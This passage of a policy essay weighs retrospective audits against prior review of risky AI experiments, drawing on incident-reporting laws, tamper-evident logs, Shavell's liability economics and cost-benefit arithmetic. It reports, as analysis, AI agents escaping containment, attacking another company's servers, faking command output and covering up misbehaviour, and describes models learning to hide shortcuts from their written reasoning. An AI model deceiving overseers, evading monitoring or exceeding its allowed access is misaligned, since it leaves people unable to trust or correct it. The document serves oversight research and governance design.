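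The American deadlines start only when the company knows about an incident. If a developer takes nine days to notice that its agents have escaped, it still has the full 15 days to report it under California's law. A company with better monitoring will have more incidents to report, which slightly rewards companies that don't look. A deadline's effect also depends on how likely someone is to discover that it was missed. Texas A&M, for example, had seven days to report an infection and took a year.

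The fines in the two American laws are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in nearly $10 million a week. If reporting an incident would delay a product by a week, a $1 million fine would not deter concealment even if detection were certain. The European maximum for the same company would be at least $15 million, which might deter it.

California's AI law also exempts the incident reports from public records requests. A group like the Sunshine Project, which exposed the infections in Texas through such requests, could not use them to find out what an AI company had reported. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for them. Their reports can prompt for-cause investigations by the state. Requiring reports may also be easier to defend in an American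 court than licensing experiments, given the constitutional objections to prior restraint.

None of the three laws requires audits of randomly sampled experiments, and they require few experimental records. In California, a developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years. The EU Act requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that duty applies to the finished system. A company could comply with these rules and still have no usable log of an experiment that went wrong.

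### What makes a log worth auditing

An auditor needs to know whether a log is complete. Searching the log will not reveal an experiment that nobody recorded, so she needs another source to compare it with. For AI training, the use of computing power is a good source. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips all day for 30 days, using 7.2 million chip-hours. If the logged experiments account for only 6.5 million, the auditor can ask what the chips were doing for the other 700,000. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the records that auditors should see.

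This comparison works better for large experiments than for small ones, because a few agents working on an ordinary server might use too little power to stand out. It would also miss an experiment recorded under a false description, since that would leave no gap.

The log must also be hard to alter. One common method uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text it comes from. The logging software computes each new fingerprint from the latest entry together with the previous fingerprint:

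*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint after entry *n*. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 10,000, the fingerprint after that entry and every later fingerprint change. The company could send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, and the auditor could later recompute the chain from the log and check it against the fingerprints received.

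Such a chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. The July agents faked the output of some commands, and the chain would have preserved those fakes unchanged. It is therefore safer to keep the record of an agent's actions on a separate computer that the agent can't reach. In October 2026, METR recommended that companies treat the tools for observing their AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because models had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

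If a company deletes its logs after 90 days, an auditor who comes once a year can examine only about a quarter of the year's work. Storing every transcript for years may be expensive, since a single one can run to millions of words. A company could keep everything for a few months, then retain a random sample for several years along with every experiment that triggered an alert. The random sample would let an auditor estimate how often the alerts had missed a problem.

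#### When the record stops being honest

A complete and unaltered log can still contain an inaccurate account of what happened. This is a particular danger with the reasoning that models write before they act, which investigators of the July break-in found very useful.

Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, meaning a way to score well without properly doing the task. The model might learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. An auditor who counted the mentions would see the same improvement in either case.

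Olken avoided a similar difficulty in Indonesia by measuring the roads instead of trusting the villages' accounts. An auditor of an AI experiment can likewise check what the model did, for example by comparing the files it changed with the files the task required it to change. The model's reasoning can then help her decide where to look and explain what she finds, as long as the company doesn't train the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of it.

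Human researchers can learn the same habit. If every admission in a laboratory's log leads to a penalty, careful people will start to write less, and the next auditor will find fewer problems recorded.

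## Whether checking afterwards is enough when harm is irreversible

Even a complete and accurate log helps only after something has happened. Economists have studied when acting afterwards is enough, usually by comparing two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, people act without permission and pay for any harm they cause. Under safety regulation, they must meet a standard before they start. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1984, Shavell (1983) gives four tests for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

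Retrospective audit resembles liability because researchers start without asking for approval and may face a penalty later. But an auditor can penalise researchers for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed.

### Shavell's tests for a survey and an AI experiment

Liability leaves safety decisions to the people doing the work, which makes sense if they understand the risk best. The sociologist probably knows better than a board what would worry a nurse. An AI company also knows far more about its models than a government reviewer does, but it may still not know enough. For example, OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their agents' message board meant.

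Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also considers a danger that a whole industry shares but only the regulator can measure. Companies that underestimate the danger take too little care, and the regulator can correct them. An agency that received incident reports from every AI company might be in this position, since each company sees mainly its own accidents.

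If a leak from the survey led to five nurses losing their jobs, the university could probably afford to compensate them. OpenAI could presumably have paid for the damage to Hugging Face's servers too, but no company could pay for a pandemic or the collapse of a country's power grid.

In both kinds of research, harm is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. A nurse who loses her job may never learn that the survey was the reason, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI said so. Shavell points out that injurers often escape lawsuits when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Audits help because an auditor with good logs can find a violation that no victim knows about.

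Liability takes less administrative work than prior approval when research is harmless, because a court acts only after somebody sues, while a board has to read every plan. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that lawsuits may therefore suit very unlikely accidents, but that they fail when the injurer is too poor to pay. Both points apply to an AI experiment with a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Checking it afterwards would save administrative work, but whoever ran it could not pay for the damage, which is a reason to check it first.

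Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that society should directly control activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. By these tests, liability suits the survey and most AI experiments, but not experiments that could cause more harm than anyone can pay for.

### When the injurer cannot pay

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can take only the $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm. An electricity company with $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

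The gap can be far larger for AI. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans an experiment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $100,000. A $1 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the company ten times what it expected to save. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, the company would face no penalty at all. Its managers would still want to avoid such a disaster to protect their own lives, but that doesn't give them a reason to consider everyone else's.

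Audits can partly solve this problem if the fine is for skipping the precaution instead of for causing the disaster. The company saves $1 million by skipping it. At a 5% audit rate, a fine of more than $20 million would deter the company, which could pay that much. But the regulator has to know in advance which precaution to require, and it can't if nobody has identified the danger.

Compulsory insurance is another remedy, because the company would pay for the risk through its premiums before any accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance would have to be compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring itself against losses it would never have to pay. However, no insurer could pay $1 trillion. Shavell also warns that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer can't observe what they do. For example, a utility with $200 million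 of its own and a $1 billion policy might spend less on training its operators. An insurer could confirm that an AI company had installed a sandbox, but would find it harder to tell whether staff would act on an alert.

Shavell's other remedies also have drawbacks. Requiring a minimum level of wealth would exclude small, careful laboratories along with reckless ones. The threat of prison might deter managers who would not mind bankrupting their company, but imprisonment is expensive for society. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that lawsuits are reasonably well suited to many ordinary harms from AI but much weaker as a way to govern the development of the most advanced models.

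### A condition for prior review

Whether a review before the start is worthwhile depends on what it can prevent. A simple condition is

*c* × *q* × *L* > *K*

where *c* is the chance that reviewers catch the problem, *q* is the probability of harm without review, *L* is the part of the harm that later checking would not avert, and *K* is the cost of review and delay. The numbers below are illustrative.

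| | Survey | AI experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm that later checking would not avert | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected harm | $10 | $100,000 |
| Average saving if review catches 30% of problems | $3 | $30,000 |
| Cost of review | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The AI experiment is a hundred times less likely to go wrong, yet reviewing it saves six times what the review costs. Reviewing the survey would be a waste even if harm were certain, because 30% of $10,000 is only $3,000. (This leaves out any improvement that researchers make because they know a board will read the plan, and it puts a price on injuries that some people would refuse to price.)

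The probability of harm is the least certain number in this calculation. Review of the AI experiment breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 600,000, and nobody can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million. The cost of delay can matter just as much. If waiting for the reviewers cost the company $1 million, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 3,000.

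Given this uncertainty, the value of review should be calculated from the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is, rather than from the most likely one alone. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the risk is 1 in 10 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. If the lower figure is right, review saves only $300. But the weighted average is about 1 in 100,000, which again gives a saving of about $30,000, nearly all of it due to the 10% chance that the risk is higher.

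The same arithmetic can justify reviewing almost any experiment. If the imagined harm is $100 trillion, a $5,000 review is worth its cost even if the probability of harm is 1 in 6 billion, and nobody can prove that an ordinary experiment's risk is lower than that. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn regulators against imposing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. A reasonable safeguard is to use the formula only when there is a specific account of how the experiment could cause the disaster.

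### The value of waiting

Irreversibility adds a reason for caution that the condition above leaves out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people may soon learn more about what the area is worth, developing it now has a further drawback, because it removes the chance to use that knowledge. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value.

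An AI experiment might be worth $10 million but have a 1% chance of causing $900 million of harm. Running it now has an expected value of $1 million. If three months of tests would show for certain whether it is dangerous, and the delay would cost $2 million, the laboratory should wait. It would then have a 99% chance of running the experiment safely and gaining $8 million. Waiting is therefore worth $7.9 million on average.

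Waiting is useful only because someone learns something in the meantime. If the plan sat in a queue for three months, the laboratory would lose $2 million and learn nothing. Sometimes the only way to learn is to run a smaller version of the experiment, with ten agents instead of thousands and no network connection. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Critics of IRBs argue that this happened to heart patients who died while a trial was waiting for approval.

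The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, as they usually do with other dangers. An existential risk threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so nobody gets to learn from the first error. Mark and Scher make a similar argument about AI. The United States created its aviation regulator in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and they fear that a response of this kind would come too late for AI that people can't control.

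Bostrom's argument rules out waiting for the catastrophe itself, but it leaves room for learning from smaller failures that come before it, which retrospective audits are good at finding. The agents at OpenAI were breaking rules more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Audits can therefore help with the largest risks only if such warnings come first and someone acts on them. One incident can't show that warnings will always come first, and a system clever enough to hide its early failures might give none.

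### Which experiments belong on the list

An AI experiment is a candidate for irreversible harm if its effects could continue after the researchers switch it off. Four kinds seem to qualify:

- tests of highly capable agents without their usual safeguards, if the agents might reach other people's computers
- training or internal use of systems that can do AI research largely by themselves, since hidden faults might pass to the models they help to build
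- studies that would publish a powerful model's weights or a working method of attack, because nobody can recall the copies
- laboratory work that builds a dangerous organism from an AI's design

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). That supports putting systems with this ability on the list, although the code concerns risk assessment by companies, not permission from a regulator.

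Most AI research does not risk irreversible harm. If a team tests a model on exam questions, examines the internals of a small model or trains one to bluff at poker on an isolated computer, it can delete the result and start again. The research may still be wrong or unfair to someone, but an auditor can deal with that later.

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose four risk levels for research on AI that deceives. They score each project on reversibility, severity, the number of people it might affect, how vulnerable those people are, and how many ethical principles it might compromise. The worst of the five scores sets the level, so good scores on the other four can't offset irreversible harm.

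An agent that bluffs at Liar's Poker is placed in the lowest level, while a study of models that word legislation misleadingly, without stating anything false, is placed in the highest, which requires notice to a regulator and outside security audits. Running that study would have hurt almost no one. It is in the highest level because of what other people might do with the technique, which is a reason to review the publication more carefully than the experiment.

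Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, worries about a slower kind of harm, in which many experiments each make AI a little more capable until somebody builds a system nobody can control. He doesn't say which research governments should ban. He cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips for about half the technical innovations in two leading models. If the danger comes from accumulated knowledge, a list of individually dangerous experiments will miss much of that danger.

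In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain able to control AI and oppose drastic restrictions based on the fear of superintelligence. A regulator who agreed with them would have little reason to require prior approval for research systems just because they were highly capable, but might still require it for tests of agents that can attack other people's computers, since such attacks have already happened.

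### Approval regulation for AI

In prior review, an IRB mostly reads a plan. Drug companies face a stronger check, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. The regulator makes a company carry out tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. A drug has to pass through trials of increasing size before its maker can sell it. Because the regulator can refuse approval, companies have a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and those that will need approval for their next drug have a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

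This system depends on conditions that AI may not meet. A drug's molecule stays the same, so regulators know what they have approved. They also know which companies are developing drugs, can see trials taking place, and have decades of data on dangers such as liver damage. But a customer can change an AI model's behaviour by training it further, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Testers have no established measures of catastrophic risk. A company might also develop a model in secret, though the largest training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators could notice.

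Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI might not exist yet but could develop, as they did over decades for American drug regulation. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them after they had gone on sale. Review before sale began only in the 1930s, after crises and advances in the science of testing. They admit that this gradual approach has a serious flaw, because the worst risks from AI could create conditions that are hard to escape.

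Prior approval may suit a single experiment better than a finished model. An experiment has a plan, a start date and someone in charge, and no customer will modify it afterwards. Reviewers would still lack reliable tests for catastrophic risk, but they could require a smaller experiment first and check its logs.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that companies first have to notify the government about their largest training runs, then assess the risks beforehand, and perhaps eventually get a regulator's approval. Some biological experiments and rocket launches already need such approval. According to the paper, the risk assessments should add little work because companies already plan these runs at length. That is plausible for a run lasting months, but not for the thousands of small experiments a company may do in between. Mark and Scher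 think Congress would have to pass a new law to set up an approval system in the United States, and that normal rule-making might be too slow for AI.

### Objections to prior review

Reviewers may fail to see the danger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated assessments can't reliably predict harm that emerges only when an AI system is used in the real world, and that what happens afterwards deserves more attention, including who pays and how quickly. Carpenter and Ezell give a precedent from finance, where the stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

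In the example of the $10 billion harm, a $5,000 review breaks even if reviewers have a catch rate of just 5%. But reviewers are probably worst at recognising the unfamiliar dangers that could do the most damage, so a catch rate measured on ordinary problems would be too optimistic. The July incident suggests that reviewers will do better if they can read the records of earlier runs. Compensation afterwards is valuable when there is someone left to compensate, but it can't replace prevention when there isn't.

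Review may also lead some laboratories to move to countries with weaker rules, and Scher thinks clusters of a few chips are effectively undetectable anywhere. Suppose there are 100 equally dangerous experiments, review stops 30% of those it covers, and 20 move abroad to avoid it. Of the 80 that stay, 56 go ahead, so 76 take place in total. Review still reduces the total danger unless moving makes those 20 experiments at least 2.2 times as dangerous. It might, if the researchers leave behind good security and colleagues who would object. But strict rules can also spread. European drug regulators were once more lenient than American ones but later moved towards the American standard.

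The objection about delay is strongest for safety research, which often has to create the thing it studies. Starace and colleagues compare it with the study of viruses, because nobody can develop good ways to detect deceptive AI without building some. They also argue that capable models learn to deceive without anyone teaching them, so banning the research would not prevent deception. If review held up a method that would have prevented an accident elsewhere, that loss would belong in *K*, although nobody would see it. Scher expects that software could review plans much faster than an IRB, but it would need to recognise dangerous ones, and he admits that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

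Others would put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand accidents and recover from them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society that forbids every trial until someone proves it safe will stop learning, and may end up less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI and favour stronger defences outside the AI companies, such as better computer security. Hugging Face's defences stopped the July attack a week before OpenAI knew about it.

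Unlike permission, resilience also protects people from secret projects, foreign laboratories and criminals. It reduces *L* in the cost condition for every experiment. If better defences halved the harm in the AI example to $5 billion, review would still save $15,000, three times its cost, so a country can sensibly have both review and resilience. Resilience fails when too little survives to rebuild from, and Mark and Scher doubt that it could work at all against a system more intelligent than people.

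### A mixed design

Shavell found that regulation and liability often work best together. A regulator who can't see everyone's circumstances has to set one standard based on the average risk. People who pose little risk then take more care than is worthwhile, and people who pose a great deal take too little. If they are also liable for harm, the regulator can lower the standard, because the people who pose the most risk will do more than the minimum to avoid paying damages. But if they can't pay or probably won't be sued, liability adds nothing and the regulator can't lower the standard.

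In research, this supports light rules backed by penalties for most projects, and strict rules for the few that could do more harm than anyone can pay for. A regulator could list those few and require prior review for them, while letting researchers register all other experiments, start at once and face random audits. The regulator could also monitor the listed experiments while they run, with the power to stop them, and check at random whether researchers had classified their work correctly. The rules for genetic engineering already sort experiments in roughly this way.

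Suppose researchers run 10,000 AI experiments a year. One hundred are as dangerous as the AI experiment in the earlier table, and the rest are as safe as the survey. Researchers wrongly register ten of the dangerous ones as ordinary. Checkers notice half of the mistakes in the classifications they check and send those experiments for review.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|
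| Review all 10,000 | $50 million | $3.03 million |
| Review only the 90 that researchers list | $450,000 | $2.7 million |
| The same, plus a $50 check of a random 5% of the others | $476,000 | $2.71 million |
| The same, plus a $10 automatic check of all the others | $574,000 | $2.85 million |

Reviewing everything costs more than a hundred times as much as reviewing the short list and averts only 12% more harm. The random checks find one dangerous experiment every four years, so catching mistakes hardly covers their cost. Like other sampled audits, they are more useful for measurement and deterrence. An automatic check of every registration is worthwhile if it costs less than about $13 per experiment and the software detects half the mistakes. Both checks should happen before the experiment starts, or at least on the same day.

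In this example, review catches only 30% of the problems, so the 90 listed experiments would still cause $6.3 million of expected harm. If live monitoring stopped half of that harm in time, it would avert $3.15 million, more than the review did. This estimate may be too favorable to monitoring, because a monitor designed for familiar problems may also miss an agent that behaves in ways no reviewer foresaw.

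Monitoring also has to lead to a quick stop, which it failed to do at OpenAI in June. For high-risk studies of deception, Starace and colleagues propose that researchers set thresholds in advance that automatically end the experiment when crossed. This avoids an argument about whether to stop while the experiment is running, though it will also end some harmless experiments. A person should also be responsible for what the thresholds miss. Scher cites the precedent of nuclear power, where the American regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978.

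The sampled audits would help keep the list up to date. If auditors found that agents in supposedly ordinary experiments had reached the internet, the regulator could add that kind of experiment to the list. It could also remove kinds that had caused no trouble for years, but it should be slower to remove those with the largest possible harm. By the rule of three, even 1,000 safe runs are compatible with a risk of 3 in 1,000 per run, which is far too high for a catastrophe.

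Researchers must also keep the promises they make to win approval. Companies owed the FDA 85 follow-up studies on drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite. A company has less reason to cooperate once it has approval. A reviewer of AI experiments could approve one stage at a time and refuse to approve the next until the laboratory hands over the logs from the previous one.

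None of these measures would work on a laboratory that doesn't register its research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any restriction on AI research, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have the best chance of finding them.
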